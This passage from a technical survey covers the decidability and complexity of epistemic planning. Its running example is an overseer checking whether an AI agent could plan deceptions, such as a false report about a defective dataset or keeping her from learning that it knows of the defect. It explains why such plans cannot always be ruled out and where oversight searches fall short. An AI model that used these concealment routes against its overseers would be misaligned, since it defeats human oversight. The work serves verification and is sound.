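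The product update pairs w1 with both events, because the messenger may or may not arrive in the same circumstances, but it pairs w2 only with e2, so the new state has three worlds. In the false report, each world was paired with only one event because the preconditions d and ¬d exclude each other. General b now knows d, but a does not know that b knows it. If the messenger returns safely with a confirmation, a learns that b knows d, but b does not know that the confirmation arrived, and the state has four worlds. After n safe trips, the state is a chain of n + 2 worlds, and in the last one a has not decided to attack. The generals therefore never reach common knowledge of d, in which both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

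Secret actions often make states grow in this way. *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander, 2013) gives an example in which somebody privately tells one person that p is true while another person thinks that nothing is happening. In a world where p is true, either the private message or nothing could occur, so the new state contains two copies of that world, and a state with two worlds grows to three. Telling the other person in the same way completes a plan for both people to know p without either knowing that the other does, a goal that involves some concealment.

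Plan existence can be decidable even when actions can produce new states without end. The coordinated attack belongs to T(0, 0), which is decidable because its states grow in a pattern regular enough for a finite automaton to describe. The undecidable classes also allow actions whose effects depend on what people know in the current state.

### Planning tasks that imitate computers

No algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it eventually halts. Most undecidability proofs for epistemic planning are reductions from this halting problem. They translate any program into a planning task that has a solution exactly when the program halts. An epistemic state represents the contents of the computer's memory, each action carries out a step of the program, and the goal formula is true once the program has halted. Since epistemic states can grow without limit, they can represent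 a memory of any size.

Bolander and Andersen (2011) gave the first proof in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*. Their planning tasks had three agents and imitated Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. The actions changed facts, e.g., by writing a symbol on the tape, so the difficulty might have come from changing the world and had little to do with beliefs.

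Aucher and Bolander disproved this two years later, using tasks that need only two agents and have actions that change only beliefs. They used these tasks to simulate two-counter machines. Such a machine has a program and two counters, each holding a natural number. It can add 1 to a counter, jump to another line of the program, or halt. It can also test a counter, jumping to another line if the counter is at 0 and subtracting 1 otherwise. The halting problem is undecidable even for machines this simple.

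In the version with one agent and no conditions on the links, a chain of worlds represents a number. The state contains one chain for the current line of the program and one for each counter. The action that adds 1 to a counter has one event that copies every world in the chain except the last, one that copies only the second-last, and one that copies only the last. The second-last world meets the preconditions of two events, so it is copied twice and the chain becomes one world longer, which adds 1 to the counter. The coordinated attack duplicates a world in the same way.

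For two agents whose links form equivalence relations, Aucher and Bolander replace each world in the chain with a group of three and alternate between the agents' links. The chains then consist of what one agent thinks the other thinks the first thinks, and so on. This version matters most for concealment because equivalence relations rule out false belief, so the agents can be ignorant but never mistaken. Plan existence is still undecidable, so even an overseer who could never be deceived would have no general method for ruling out a plan.

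The length of a chain represents the current program line, so the preconditions that check this length become deeper as the program gets longer. *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber, 2016) reduces the depth to 2, again without postconditions. It gives each program line its own labelled world, and only the world for the current line has a link leading onwards. An action's precondition can identify that world by checking its label and the links up to two steps ahead, however long the program is.

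In all these proofs the list of actions depends on the program. Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2018), in *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning*, needed only one action, which never varies. They imitated a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. One such automaton, with 18 symbols, can carry out any computation. Five basic facts are enough to tell 18 symbols apart, and a sixth marks every other world so that formulas can distinguish left from right. With two agents, equivalence relations, these six facts, one action and one fixed goal, plan existence is undecidable even though only the starting state varies from task to task. (The goal mentions common knowledge. Avoiding this takes two more actions.)

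When an agent has only one action, a plan is just a number of repetitions, and the only question is whether repeating the action ever achieves the goal. There may be no general method for predicting even this, so restricting an agent to a short list of permitted actions does not in itself make its plans predictable.

### The last open class

Bolander and colleagues showed in 2020 that deep nesting adds little if actions can change facts. Suppose an action has the precondition "A believes that O knows p". One preparatory action can record whether O knows p in a new fact, q, and another can record whether A believes q in a new fact, r. The original action then needs only r as its precondition. They used this device to translate every task in every class T(m, n) into a task in T(1, 0), and also into one in T(0, 1). Together with the earlier proofs, this settled every class except T(1, −1), where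 preconditions have depth at most 1 and no action changes a fact. The device fails there because the actions cannot record anything. Bolander still listed the class as open in October 2023.

In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (April 2026), Achilleos proved that the plan existence problem is undecidable. He started from a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. Each block in the puzzle has one string of 0s and 1s written above another. Given a few types of block and unlimited copies of each, the puzzle is to determine whether one can lay blocks in a row so that the upper strings, read left to right, spell the same sequence as the lower ones.

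Take these types, with the upper string first:

- block 1: 1 over 111
- block 2: 10111 over 10
- block 3: 10 over 0

The order 2, 1, 1, 3 is a match, since both rows read 101111110. Block 2 puts the upper row three symbols ahead. The first copy of block 1 cuts the lead to one, the second puts the lower row one symbol ahead, and block 3 makes the rows equal. No algorithm can determine, for every set of blocks, whether a matching order exists.

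Achilleos turns a set of blocks into a planning task. The simplest version has one agent, with no conditions on its links. Two paths of worlds lead away from the actual world, one for each row, and each world on a path carries a 0 or a 1. Each path ends in a store, which is a world for 0 and a world for 1 linked in both directions. Because preconditions of depth 1 can only test worlds at most one link away, the worlds also have links to marker worlds that indicate their role. For example, an event with the precondition "the agent considers the store marker possible" applies only to worlds in a store.

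The action "add block 2" contains a chain of five events for the upper row. Their preconditions require the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1 from the store. The store's world for 1 satisfies four of these preconditions and its world for 0 satisfies one, so the product update produces five new worlds, linked in the right order to spell 10111. Two more events add 10 to the lower row in the same way. Further events copy the stores for use with the next block.

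The plan must eventually switch from adding blocks to checking them. The switch is an action with a single event, which removes the stores and a marker showing that the first stage is still under way. Adding a block requires that marker, so no blocks can be added after the switch. The switch also requires at least one block, because two empty rows would match trivially.

The second stage has one deleting action for each symbol. "Delete 0" removes the last world from both rows if both end in 0. If either row ends in 1 or has nothing left, the action creates a permanent sign of failure. The goal is to have both rows empty and no sign of failure. For the match above, the plan runs as follows.

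| Step | Action | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add block 2 | 10111 | 10 |
| 2 | add block 1 | 101111 | 10111 |
| 3 | add block 1 | 1011111 | 10111111 |
| 4 | add block 3 | 101111110 | 101111110 |
| 5 | switch | 101111110 | 101111110 |
| 6 | delete 0 | 10111111 | 10111111 |
| 7–12 | delete 1, six times | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | delete 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | delete 1 | empty | empty |

The plan has 14 steps, of which four add blocks, one is a switch and nine are deletions. Every plan that reaches the goal has this form, and its first stage gives the order of the blocks. A plan therefore exists exactly when the blocks have a match, so an algorithm for T(1, −1) would solve Post's puzzle.

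The version for two agents works under any conditions on their links, including that they be equivalence relations. It alternates between the agents' links, as Aucher and Bolander did, and puts a separator after every symbol. The plan must delete the separators too, so it takes 4 + 1 + 18 = 23 steps. By the end of the first stage, the last symbol is 18 links from the actual world, so referring to it takes a statement 18 levels deep, of the form "agent 1 thinks it possible that agent 2 thinks it possible that ...". The preconditions still never refer to anything more than one link ahead.

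One lemma in the proof shows that, when no action changes facts, an agent who believes a plain statement of fact keeps believing it whatever happens next. This makes the switch irreversible. It also limits concealment, because once an overseer knows that the data have a defect, no later action of this type can make her ignorant of it again. (The same property caused the trouble when an inspector corrected her false belief.) Her beliefs about other people's beliefs can still change back and forth, and the long strings of symbols in the two-agent version consist of such beliefs.

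### The completed map

Achilleos's result settles the last open case in the classification by modal depth. The table's rows give the maximum depth of the preconditions, and its columns give the maximum depth of the postconditions.

| | No postconditions | Depth 0 | Depth 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth 0** | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| **Depth 1** | undecidable (2026) | undecidable | undecidable |
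| **Depth 2 or more** | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Plan existence is decidable only if the actions depend on nothing but plain facts. The overseer's alarm depends on her knowledge, since it halts the release once she knows of the defect, and this makes plan existence undecidable. The early proofs covered an alarm that also cuts off the agent's access to the data, but the case of an alarm that changes no facts remained open until 2026. The problem is undecidable whether she acts on her own knowledge of the defect or waits until she knows that the agent knows.

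The undecidable entries hold for two or more agents, whatever the conditions on their links. With one agent, the answer depends on negative introspection, the property that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. For actions that change only beliefs, Aucher and Bolander found that the one-agent problem is decidable for the standard logics with negative introspection and undecidable for those without it. Achilleos found the same boundary at depth 1 and proved that the problem on the decidable side is NP-complete. Bolander and Andersen had already shown that one-agent planning is decidable with equivalence relations, even if actions change facts.

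The reason is easiest to see with a single agent, equivalence relations and no postconditions. The state then amounts to a list of the combinations of facts that the agent considers possible. Actions can only remove combinations from this list, so no plan needs more steps than the list had entries at the start. With a second agent, the state must also record what each agent thinks the other has ruled out, and that record has no maximum size.

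These one-agent results can apply to an overseer. Aucher and Bolander describe planning tasks from the standpoint of an omniscient outsider, so the planner need not be one of the agents in the model. A task in which a fully informed AI agent plans around one overseer can therefore be modelled as a one-agent task, where the only beliefs are the overseer's. Suppose the actions change no facts, and the plan depends only on what she believes about the data and about her own beliefs. Plan existence is then decidable if she has both positive and negative introspection. This holds even if she is deceived about the data, because introspection requires her to be right only about her own beliefs. Decidability is no longer guaranteed in general when the plan also depends on what she thinks the AI agent believes, or on what a second overseer thinks she knows.

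### What a search can establish

Plan existence is thus semi-decidable but not decidable. An overseer who tries longer and longer plans will eventually find a deceptive one if it exists, but not having found one never proves that none exists.

For example, removing block 2 from the blocks in Achilleos's proof leaves block 1 (1 over 111) and block 3 (10 over 0), which cannot produce a match. Block 3 cannot come first, because its upper string begins with 1 and its lower string with 0. A match would therefore have to begin with some number k of copies of block 1, which put k ones in the upper row and 3k in the lower. Adding block 3 then puts a 0 in position k + 2 of the upper row, where the lower row has a 1. If block 3 never appears, the rows have different lengths. The corresponding planning task therefore has no solution, but the search would never establish this, because it can always try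 one more copy of block 1.

We ruled out a plan here by reasoning about the particular blocks, but such a proof is not always available. For any reliable proof system whose proofs a computer can check, there are tasks that have no deceptive plan but for which the system cannot prove this. Suppose instead that some such system had a proof for every task without a plan. An overseer could then search through all the plans and all the proofs in parallel. One of the searches would always succeed, so she would have a method for deciding whether a plan exists, which is impossible.

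A similar argument shows that no computable rule can calculate, from the description of any task, a number N such that if the task has a plan, it has one with at most N steps. With such a rule, an overseer could decide whether a plan exists by checking every plan of up to N steps, and no general method can decide this. So for any computable formula, such as 2^(2^n) for a task of size n, some solvable tasks have no plan that short.

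This asymmetry favours the agent. It needs just one plan that works, and a long enough search will find one if it exists. The overseer needs to know that no such plan exists, and no method can prove this in every case where it is true. She can still use a method that is never wrong but sometimes fails to reach a verdict, such as one that approves a system only when it has found a proof that no deceptive plan exists. Undecidability means that such a method must leave some harmless systems without approval, but it does not make the approvals any less reliable.

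### Are the hard cases contrived?

One may reasonably object that the proofs concern tasks no overseer will ever meet, since nobody designs an oversight procedure to simulate a cellular automaton. The objection is right that undecidability is a property of a class of tasks. Any single task either has a solution or does not, and it may be possible to tell which even if the task belongs to an undecidable class.

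Many tasks in T(1, −1) are easy. Bolander and colleagues give a version of the riddle about Anne and Bill, who hold consecutive numbers. Both know that Anne's is even, Bill's is odd and neither exceeds some maximum. They may only announce truthfully whether they know each other's number, and the goal is for both to know. Suppose that the maximum is 6, Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says that she does not know Bill's number, so he learns that she doesn't have 0. Bill can then announce that he knows her number, from which she learns that he has 1. If the maximum is 2, however, Anne knows from the start that Bill has 1, but Bill cannot tell whether she has 0 or 2. Neither of the two possible announcements removes a world, so the state never changes, and checking those two is enough to rule out a plan.

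The goals in these proofs require that a machine has halted or that two rows of symbols are empty, not that anyone is deceived. But a deception is easy to add. We can introduce an overseer who does not know that the data have a defect, and allow the agent to file a false report that the data are sound only when the original goal holds. A plan that makes her believe the data are sound then exists exactly when the original task has a solution. If that task is one of Achilleos's, the precondition for filing the report has depth 2 because it contains his goal, so this construction gives an undecidable family of deception problems in T(2, −1).

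The task that Lê Cong and colleagues constructed also weakens the objection, because it has only two agents and six facts. Almost any real oversight arrangement would involve more, so an overseer cannot assume that her case is safe because it is small. Their result doesn't show that realistic cases are hard, though, because the starting states in their proof encode programs, and nothing suggests that the starting state of an ordinary audit does.

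A better test is whether a task has the features that the proofs need. Bolander and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of growing states and complicated preconditions, and plan existence becomes decidable when either is absent. Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of hardness, and notes that his proof depends on actions in which several events can apply to the same world. The false report has no such overlap, because its preconditions are d and ¬d, and neither does an alarm with the preconditions "O knows d" and "O does not know d". A task built only from actions like these lies in T(1, −1), but its states never grow, so an algorithm can decide whether a plan exists.

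However, both features can easily occur together in real oversight. An agent that may or may not have sent a private message produces overlapping events, and an overseer who responds to what she knows introduces preconditions about knowledge. Adding secret channels to an arrangement that already has alarms can therefore remove the guarantee that plan existence is decidable. Losing that guarantee leaves open whether the particular arrangement is hard.

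The proofs also assume that agents can hold beliefs about beliefs to any depth, and Aucher and Bolander include that condition in their conclusion. The 23-step plan uses 18 levels for a match of only nine symbols, and longer matches need more. No human overseer reasons to that depth about what others think she thinks. If neither she nor the agent reasons beyond a few levels, a model with unlimited depth includes plans that depend on distinctions neither of them makes.

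The simplest way to restore decidability is to limit the length of the plan. If the agent can take at most 50 actions before an inspection that it cannot influence, only finitely many plans matter, and a computer can in principle check them all. With ten available actions, there are 10⁵⁰ plans of exactly 50 steps, so checking them one by one would take far too long, but the problem is decidable. The limit has to come from the arrangement itself, such as a deadline or a cap on the number of actions, because no general rule can calculate a sufficient limit from the description of the task. It must also count every action that could affect anyone's beliefs. If the agent can send uncounted messages, checking every plan of 50 steps does not rule out a longer one.

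## Restricted problems that can be decided, and their cost

An agent limited to 50 steps, with ten actions to choose from at each, has 10⁵⁰ possible plans, but checking them takes only a modest amount of memory. In their 2020 overview, Bolander and colleagues prove that finding a plan within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, if a limit of 50 steps adds 50 to the size of the input. A computer can try the plans one at a time, reusing the same memory, and can test the goal without writing out the final epistemic state, which may have doubled in size at every step. The time needed may still be exponential.

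Other restrictions leave the length of the plan open. Some limit the actions, and the overview gives these costs for them:

| Restriction on the actions | If no action changes facts | If actions can change facts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone observes every action | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only one event can happen in any given world | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Events depend only on plain facts | PSPACE-complete | decidable, at a higher cost |

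Two further approaches limit what the agents can know about one another, or how deeply the planner reasons about their beliefs.

### States that cannot grow

An action is separable if the preconditions of any two of its events contradict each other, as in the false report and the overseer's alarm. Applying a separable action never makes a state larger, whatever the modal depth of the preconditions.

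If separable actions change no facts, every action that has an effect removes a world or a link, and no later action can restore it. A plan therefore needs no more steps than the total number of worlds and links in the starting state. Before the false report there were two worlds and six links (two for A and four for O), so eight steps are enough. With ten separable actions there are 111,111,110 plans of at most eight steps, and a computer can check them all. If none of them is deceptive, the overseer knows that longer plans aren't deceptive either.

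If the actions can also change facts, the state still never grows. But facts can change back and forth, so a plan may pass through exponentially many states before it reaches the goal. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning without beliefs.

The simplest separable actions are public ones, which have a single event that everyone observes. If the overseer starts with a link from the actual world to itself, a public action preserves that link, and she never comes to believe anything false. No search is therefore needed to rule out deception when every action is public. The false report is not public in this sense, because O mistakes it for a different event. The agent can still conceal things by leaving them unsaid.

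Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber showed in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015) that choosing which truths to tell is NP-hard even with a single listener. The listener in their proof considers m worlds possible, and each of the facts p1 to pm is true in exactly one of them. Announcing that p3 is false removes the world where p3 is true. The goal is a logical formula in which "the listener considers p3 possible" replaces the variable p3, and likewise for the other variables. Choosing announcements that achieve the goal therefore amounts to finding truth values that satisfy the formula, which is the standard NP-complete problem. With 30 possible announcements, there are about a billion selections.

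To make every action separable, an overseer would have to remove every hidden option, such as a private message that the agent may or may not send, or a switch that it can secretly set to either position. This is a demanding requirement when the agent makes its own choices. However, Bolander and colleagues point out that the procedures that need less computation also work if the state happens not to grow. An overseer can therefore run them without removing the hidden options, and stop without an answer if the state grows, which avoids a misleading result.

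### Actions that depend only on facts

Hidden options are allowed if every precondition is a plain fact. As Achilleos showed, no weaker limit on their modal depth guarantees an answer.

If the actions change no facts, as in T(0, −1), their order makes no difference to what anyone believes at the end. Filing the false report twice also leaves O with the same beliefs as filing it once. Other actions may need more repetitions before they stop having new effects, but Tomasz Sadzik proved in 2006 that repeating an action with k events more than kᵈ times achieves nothing new for a goal of modal depth d. For ten events and a goal of depth 4, the limit is 10,000. A plan can therefore be described by how many times it uses each action.

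An algorithm can guess these numbers and check whether the plan works. The numbers are short when written in binary, but the plan they describe may be exponentially long. In 2015 Bolander and colleagues gave a procedure whose memory use grows with the length of the plan, which placed the problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A year later Charrier and colleagues showed that the problem is in PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. Since order does not matter, their procedure describes a world with a list of counters instead of the whole sequence of events that led to it. It tests the goal by moving between these descriptions, without writing out the full state. The 2015 paper had already shown that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete.

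Some actions in this class are easier because of how their events are linked. In a chain, each event leads to just one other, except that the last may lead to itself. The 2015 paper proves that an action with this structure never needs repeating and never increases the number of worlds that matter, so plan existence is NP-complete. In a tree, an event can lead to several others. A tree action never needs more repetitions than the tree has leaves, but plan existence is PSPACE-complete.

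The false report is a chain if the overseer is the only agent in the model. Her link from the actual event e1 leads to the truthful event e2, and her link from e2 leads back to e2. With A's link from e1 to itself added, the action is no longer a chain, but we can unfold it into a tree with k + 1 leaves that gives the same results for goals up to a chosen depth k. Modelling only the overseer's beliefs, which is possible when a fully informed agent plans around her, therefore makes the problem easier in this case too.

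The hardness proof for trees uses goals with much deeper nesting than "O believes ¬d". It starts with a chain of 2n + 2 worlds, which n actions turn into a branching structure with 2ⁿ ends, one for each assignment of true or false to n variables. In the goal, "considers it possible that" expresses "there is a value such that", and "believes that" expresses "for every value". With 20 variables, 42 worlds become a structure with over a million ends, but the goal must contain at least 20 nested operators.

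These results apply only if the overseer's responses depend on facts rather than on what she knows. They cover an alarm triggered by a sensor, for example, but not one she raises once she is convinced. If the sensor-triggered alarm also changes a fact, the task falls into a harder complexity class.

### When the actions also change facts

The coordinated attack shows how actions that change facts can keep the chain of worlds growing. Each trip changes the messenger's position, and the next trip depends on that position. If each general could instead send his message at any time, wherever the messenger was, repeating a message would add nothing and the order would not matter. Any exchange would then end in one of at most four states.

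Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu proved in 2013 that plan existence in T(0, 0) is decidable, although there can be infinitely many states. Bolander and colleagues give a proof in their overview that uses finite automata, which are machines that process a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory.

Each world can be written as a string that names a starting world and then lists the events that have happened since. An automaton can check whether a string describes a world that can arise by tracking only the current facts, because these determine which events can come next and each event changes them in a fixed way. For example, if the only events are deleting and restoring a log, and the log exists at the start, the events in a valid string alternate between "delete" and "restore", and the automaton only needs to track whether the log exists.

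A second automaton checks an agent's links between worlds. It reads two strings of the same length side by side, and the agent has a link from one world to the other exactly when she has a link between the symbols in each position. A structure is called automatic if finite automata can recognise its elements and relations in this way.

The goal "O believes ¬d" means that d is false in every string O's links lead to. Standard constructions combine automata to handle "and", "not" and "there is", which are enough to express any goal in the logic. They produce a single automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. If it accepts no string, no plan of any length reaches the goal. Otherwise, the automaton completely describes the deceptive plans, and the overseer can use it to find the shortest one or determine whether there are infinitely many.

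The construction fails if a precondition mentions knowledge, because whether an event can come next then depends on the facts in other worlds. The automaton tracks only the facts along one string, so it cannot determine this.

Each nested belief in the goal can make the automaton exponentially larger, so deciding the problem can take a very long time. According to Bolander and colleagues, Bastien Maubert showed in 2014 that the problem can be solved in (k + 1)-EXPTIME for a goal of depth k, which means the time is bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials. The goal "O believes ¬d" has depth 1, so its bound is doubly exponential, of the form 2^(2^n).

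An overseer could stay in this class by tying her responses to records. For example, she might halt the release when a failed test appears in the log, instead of when she knows that the data have a defect. The two rules are equivalent if the log contains a failed test in exactly those worlds where she knows of the defect. Otherwise the new rule changes how the oversight works, and the answer applies to her only if she follows that rule in practice. Some announcements would also take her outside the class. Bolander and colleagues prove that adding public announcements of modal depth 1 to T(0, 0), such as "I still do not know whether the data have a defect", makes the problem undecidable again.

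### Agents that keep no secrets about what they know

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) restricts the epistemic states but not the preconditions. It adds a commutativity axiom: if one agent knows that a second agent knows something, then the second knows that the first knows it. Combined with equivalence relations, this axiom makes d common knowledge between A and O whenever A knows that O knows d. In a larger group, common knowledge of d follows from a single statement of the form "A knows that B knows that C knows d" that includes every member once. The number of agents and facts then limits how many different worlds a state can contain, so the search must end. The paper leaves the exact complexity open.

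Deception in the strict sense is impossible here, because equivalence relations rule out false belief. Burigana and colleagues exclude actions that some agents do not notice, since the relations would no longer be equivalence relations after such actions. They leave a version of the axiom for belief to future work.

Concealment can satisfy the axiom if it is simple enough. In the starting state of the dataset example, A knows about the defect and O does not, which does not violate the axiom. The axiom rules out one-sided knowledge about knowledge. Suppose A secretly reads the overseer's notes and learns that she has found the defect. A knows that she knows, but she does not know that A has found this out, so the axiom fails. It also fails if she secretly monitors A and learns that A knows about the defect. Burigana and colleagues justify the axiom by pointing to cooperative tasks, in which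 agents act openly and can observe the effects of each other's actions. An overseer who assumed that A acts this openly would be assuming much of what she is trying to check.

A "no" from this method can also be misleading, because the method considers only plans in which every state satisfies the axiom. In the coordinated attack, the first safe delivery violates the axiom because general b knows that a knows d, but a does not know that b knows d. The search therefore stops immediately and correctly reports that there is no plan for common knowledge. But it would also report that there is no plan for b to know d, although the first message achieves that. A real agent can carry out plans that break the axiom, and the overseer would not learn of them from this method.

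A weaker version of the axiom requires symmetry only for statements in which "A knows that O knows that" occurs k times in a row, so it allows one-sided knowledge up to a certain depth. With k = 3, for example, the generals can deliver four messages before the state violates the axiom. Plan existence is decidable for two agents for any k, but undecidable for three or more agents once k is at least 2. This version suits one overseer watching one agent better than the original does, but adding a second overseer removes the guarantee of decidability.

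### Limiting the depth of reasoning

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner to reasoning about beliefs up to some modal depth b. At depth 2, an agent can reason about what it knows about others' knowledge, but not about what it knows about their knowledge of its own knowledge.

After each action, the planner replaces the epistemic state with the smallest state that agrees with it on all statements of depth at most b. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) describes this step, called contraction. Worlds more than b links from the actual world cannot affect statements of depth at most b, so the planner drops them. At a world i links away, the planner only has to preserve the truth of statements of depth at most b − i. At exactly b links, only the facts in the world matter, so the planner can delete that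 world and redirect its incoming links to a closer world with the same facts.

After 98 safe trips in the coordinated attack, for example, the state is a chain of 100 worlds. Contraction to depth 2 leaves only the actual world and one where general a has decided to attack but the enemy has captured the messenger. From the second trip on, the contracted state alternates between two forms, depending on which general the messenger is with. But d is true in both remaining worlds, so the contracted state makes d look like common knowledge, which the generals can never reach. The planner therefore has to keep track of the depth up to which its state is reliable.

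This depth can shrink with each action. Suppose the planner's state is correct to depth 5 and the next event has the precondition "O knows d". To check whether the event can happen in a given world, the planner has to look one link beyond that world, so the new state is correct only to depth 4. In general, an action whose conditions have depth c reduces the correct depth by c. Actions that depend only on facts don't reduce it, and no action does as long as contraction has not discarded information.

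The planner discards a sequence of actions when the remaining depth would fall below the depth of the goal. With 5 levels left and the goal "O believes ¬d", it can try four more uses of an alarm that depends on O's knowledge. The algorithm starts with the depth bound b equal to the depth of the goal and increases b by one each time the search finds no plan.

Bolander and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any plan it finds also works in the full model, where beliefs can have any depth. They also prove that it is complete up to the bound. If there is a plan of at most u steps, the actions' conditions have depth at most c, and the goal has depth o, then searching with a bound of b = cu + o will find a plan. For a five-step plan with c = 1 and o = 1, a bound of 6 is enough. If the actions depend only on facts, c is 0, so a bound equal to the goal's depth is enough for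 plans of any length. This gives another proof that T(0, 0) is decidable.

By the same argument, a search with bound b covers every plan whose action depths add up to at most b − o, no matter how many of its steps depend only on facts. Repeatedly raising b will find a plan if one exists, but like searching for longer and longer plans, it can never prove that there is none.

For a fixed b, a version of the algorithm that recognises states it has already visited always stops. Its running time depends on how many different states there can be at depth b. With two agents and one basic fact, a state at depth 0 is whether the fact is true or false, which gives 2 possibilities. A state at depth 1 also includes which of these 2 possibilities each agent considers open. There are 2² = 4 options for each agent, so the total is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. At depth 2, each agent may consider any subset of those 32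 states open, and so on.

| b | Possible states with two agents and one fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 × 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁵, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 2^(2⁶⁶ + 1), a number with about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ digits |

A second fact raises the figure for b = 2 to 2²⁰⁵⁰, which has 618 digits. With 20 facts, the figure for b = 1 has more than 631,000 digits. These are upper limits, and a particular search may reach only a few of the states. The published version, *Depth Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2025), reports better performance than an existing planner on several benchmarks.

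In general the algorithm runs in (b + 1)-EXPTIME. The abstract of the 2024 version gives the complexity as "(b + 1)-EXPTIME complete", which would mean that the problem is as hard as any in that class. But the theorems in the paper establish only the upper bound, and the abstract of the 2025 version gives only that bound. A faster algorithm may therefore exist.

Bolander and colleagues also show that epistemic planning is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the task, such as the number of available actions, if five quantities are fixed. These are the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the conditions, the depth of the goal and the length of the plan. Fixing only some of them is not enough. The running time still includes the tower of exponentials as a constant factor, so the guarantee is useful in practice only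 if the five numbers are very small or the search meets few of the possible states.

### A limit on the overseer does not bind the agent

The bound b applies to whoever runs the search. If the agent cannot reason beyond depth b, an overseer can run the same search to learn whether the agent could find a plan. But she needs evidence about the agent to know that it has this limit, and the limits of her own reasoning or computer are not evidence of that.

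Suppose she searches with b = 1 because b = 2 takes too much computation. The dataset release goes ahead unless she knows that the agent knows about the defect. This condition has depth 2, so her search skips the release and may report that there is no plan. An agent that reasons to depth 2 can see that it only has to keep her from finding out that it knows about the defect.

Soundness guarantees that any plan the search finds will work, but an overseer needs to rule plans out. If the goal and all conditions have depth at most 1, a failed search with b = 3 rules out plans with at most two steps that depend on knowledge. Ruling out plans with ten such steps would require b = 11.

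Limiting how often anyone's knowledge can affect what happens helps more than simplifying the rules. Even if the overseer acts only on what she herself knows, so that her rules have depth 1, a long plan can depend on much deeper beliefs, because each use of such a rule adds a level. But if a procedure consults her knowledge only once, before the release, and everything else depends on facts, then b = 2 covers every plan for making her believe ¬d. She has to make sure that the agent cannot trigger further consultations and that nobody else in the procedure acts on what they know.

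A limit on the agent's reasoning also does not necessarily limit what it can achieve. An agent that has learned by trial and error which reports get approved may carry out a plan that it could not have worked out by reasoning. The depth-bounded search describes an agent that plans by reasoning about beliefs, which an agent that repeats what worked before does not have to do.

In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) let agents reason about how other agents understand the available actions, but only to a fixed depth. They use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their effects. Their method turns a question about a future state into a question about the initial state without exceeding this depth. This makes the planning problem decidable, and their algorithm finds the shortest plan. An overseer who uses the method still has to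 specify how deeply the agent reasons, and if she sets the depth too low, the model may leave out some of the agent's plans.

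## Tracking beliefs about beliefs, and how deep one must go

Suppose the overseer already has the plan, either as a complete record of what the agent did or as a list of what it is about to do, and wants to know who believes what at the end. A computer can always find out by carrying out the product updates, but this can take a very large amount of computation.

van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, call the problem dynamic belief update. An instance consists of a starting state, a sequence of actions and a statement, and the question is whether the statement is true after the actions. The observer may be unsure what has happened. In that case several worlds count as actual, and the statement has to be true in all of them.

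Their subject was theory of mind, the human capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. The journal version, *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018), illustrates the problem with the Sally–Anne task, a standard test for young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally thinks the marble is. In the logic this takes one action and a statement of depth 1, like the false report about the dataset, but longer records can be much harder.

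### Why a known plan can be hard to follow

Dynamic belief update is PSPACE-complete. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard by translating quantified Boolean formulas into it. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. One such formula is "there is a value of x1 such that, for every value of x2, x1 or x2 is true", where each variable is either true or false. This formula is true because we can make x1 true. If it instead began "for every value of x1", it would be false, because both variables could be false.

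For two variables, the translation starts with a group of three worlds that an agent called a cannot tell apart. One is a plain world, which is the actual one, and the others are markers for x1 and x2. A group represents an assignment of values, in which a variable is true if its marker is present, so both variables are true at the start. (Agent 1 considers a certain fact y possible in the marker for x1, and agent 2 does in the marker for x2. This is how formulas recognise the markers.)

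Two actions follow. The first has two events that agent 1 cannot tell apart. One event copies every world, and the other copies every world except the marker for x1. The second action does the same with agent 2 and the marker for x2. The three worlds become five and then eight, in four groups:

| Group | x1 | x2 | Agent 1 cannot rule out | Agent 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (actual) | true | true | G1, G3 | G1, G2 |
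| G2 | true | false | G2, G4 | G1, G2 |
| G3 | false | true | G1, G3 | G3, G4 |
| G4 | false | false | G2, G4 | G3, G4 |

Following one of agent 1's links therefore means choosing a value for x1, and following one of agent 2's means choosing a value for x2. The first formula becomes "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes that x1 or x2 is true". This is true because agent 1 considers G1 possible, and in G1 agent 2 considers only G1 and G2 possible, and x1 is true in both. The second formula becomes "agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that x1 or x2 is true". This is false because agent 1 also considers G3 possible, and in G3 agent 2 cannot rule out G4, where x1 and x2 are both false.

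With 30 variables, the record has 30 actions and the final state has over a billion groups. As in the search for plans of limited length, a computer can test the statement without writing out the final state, so polynomial memory is enough.

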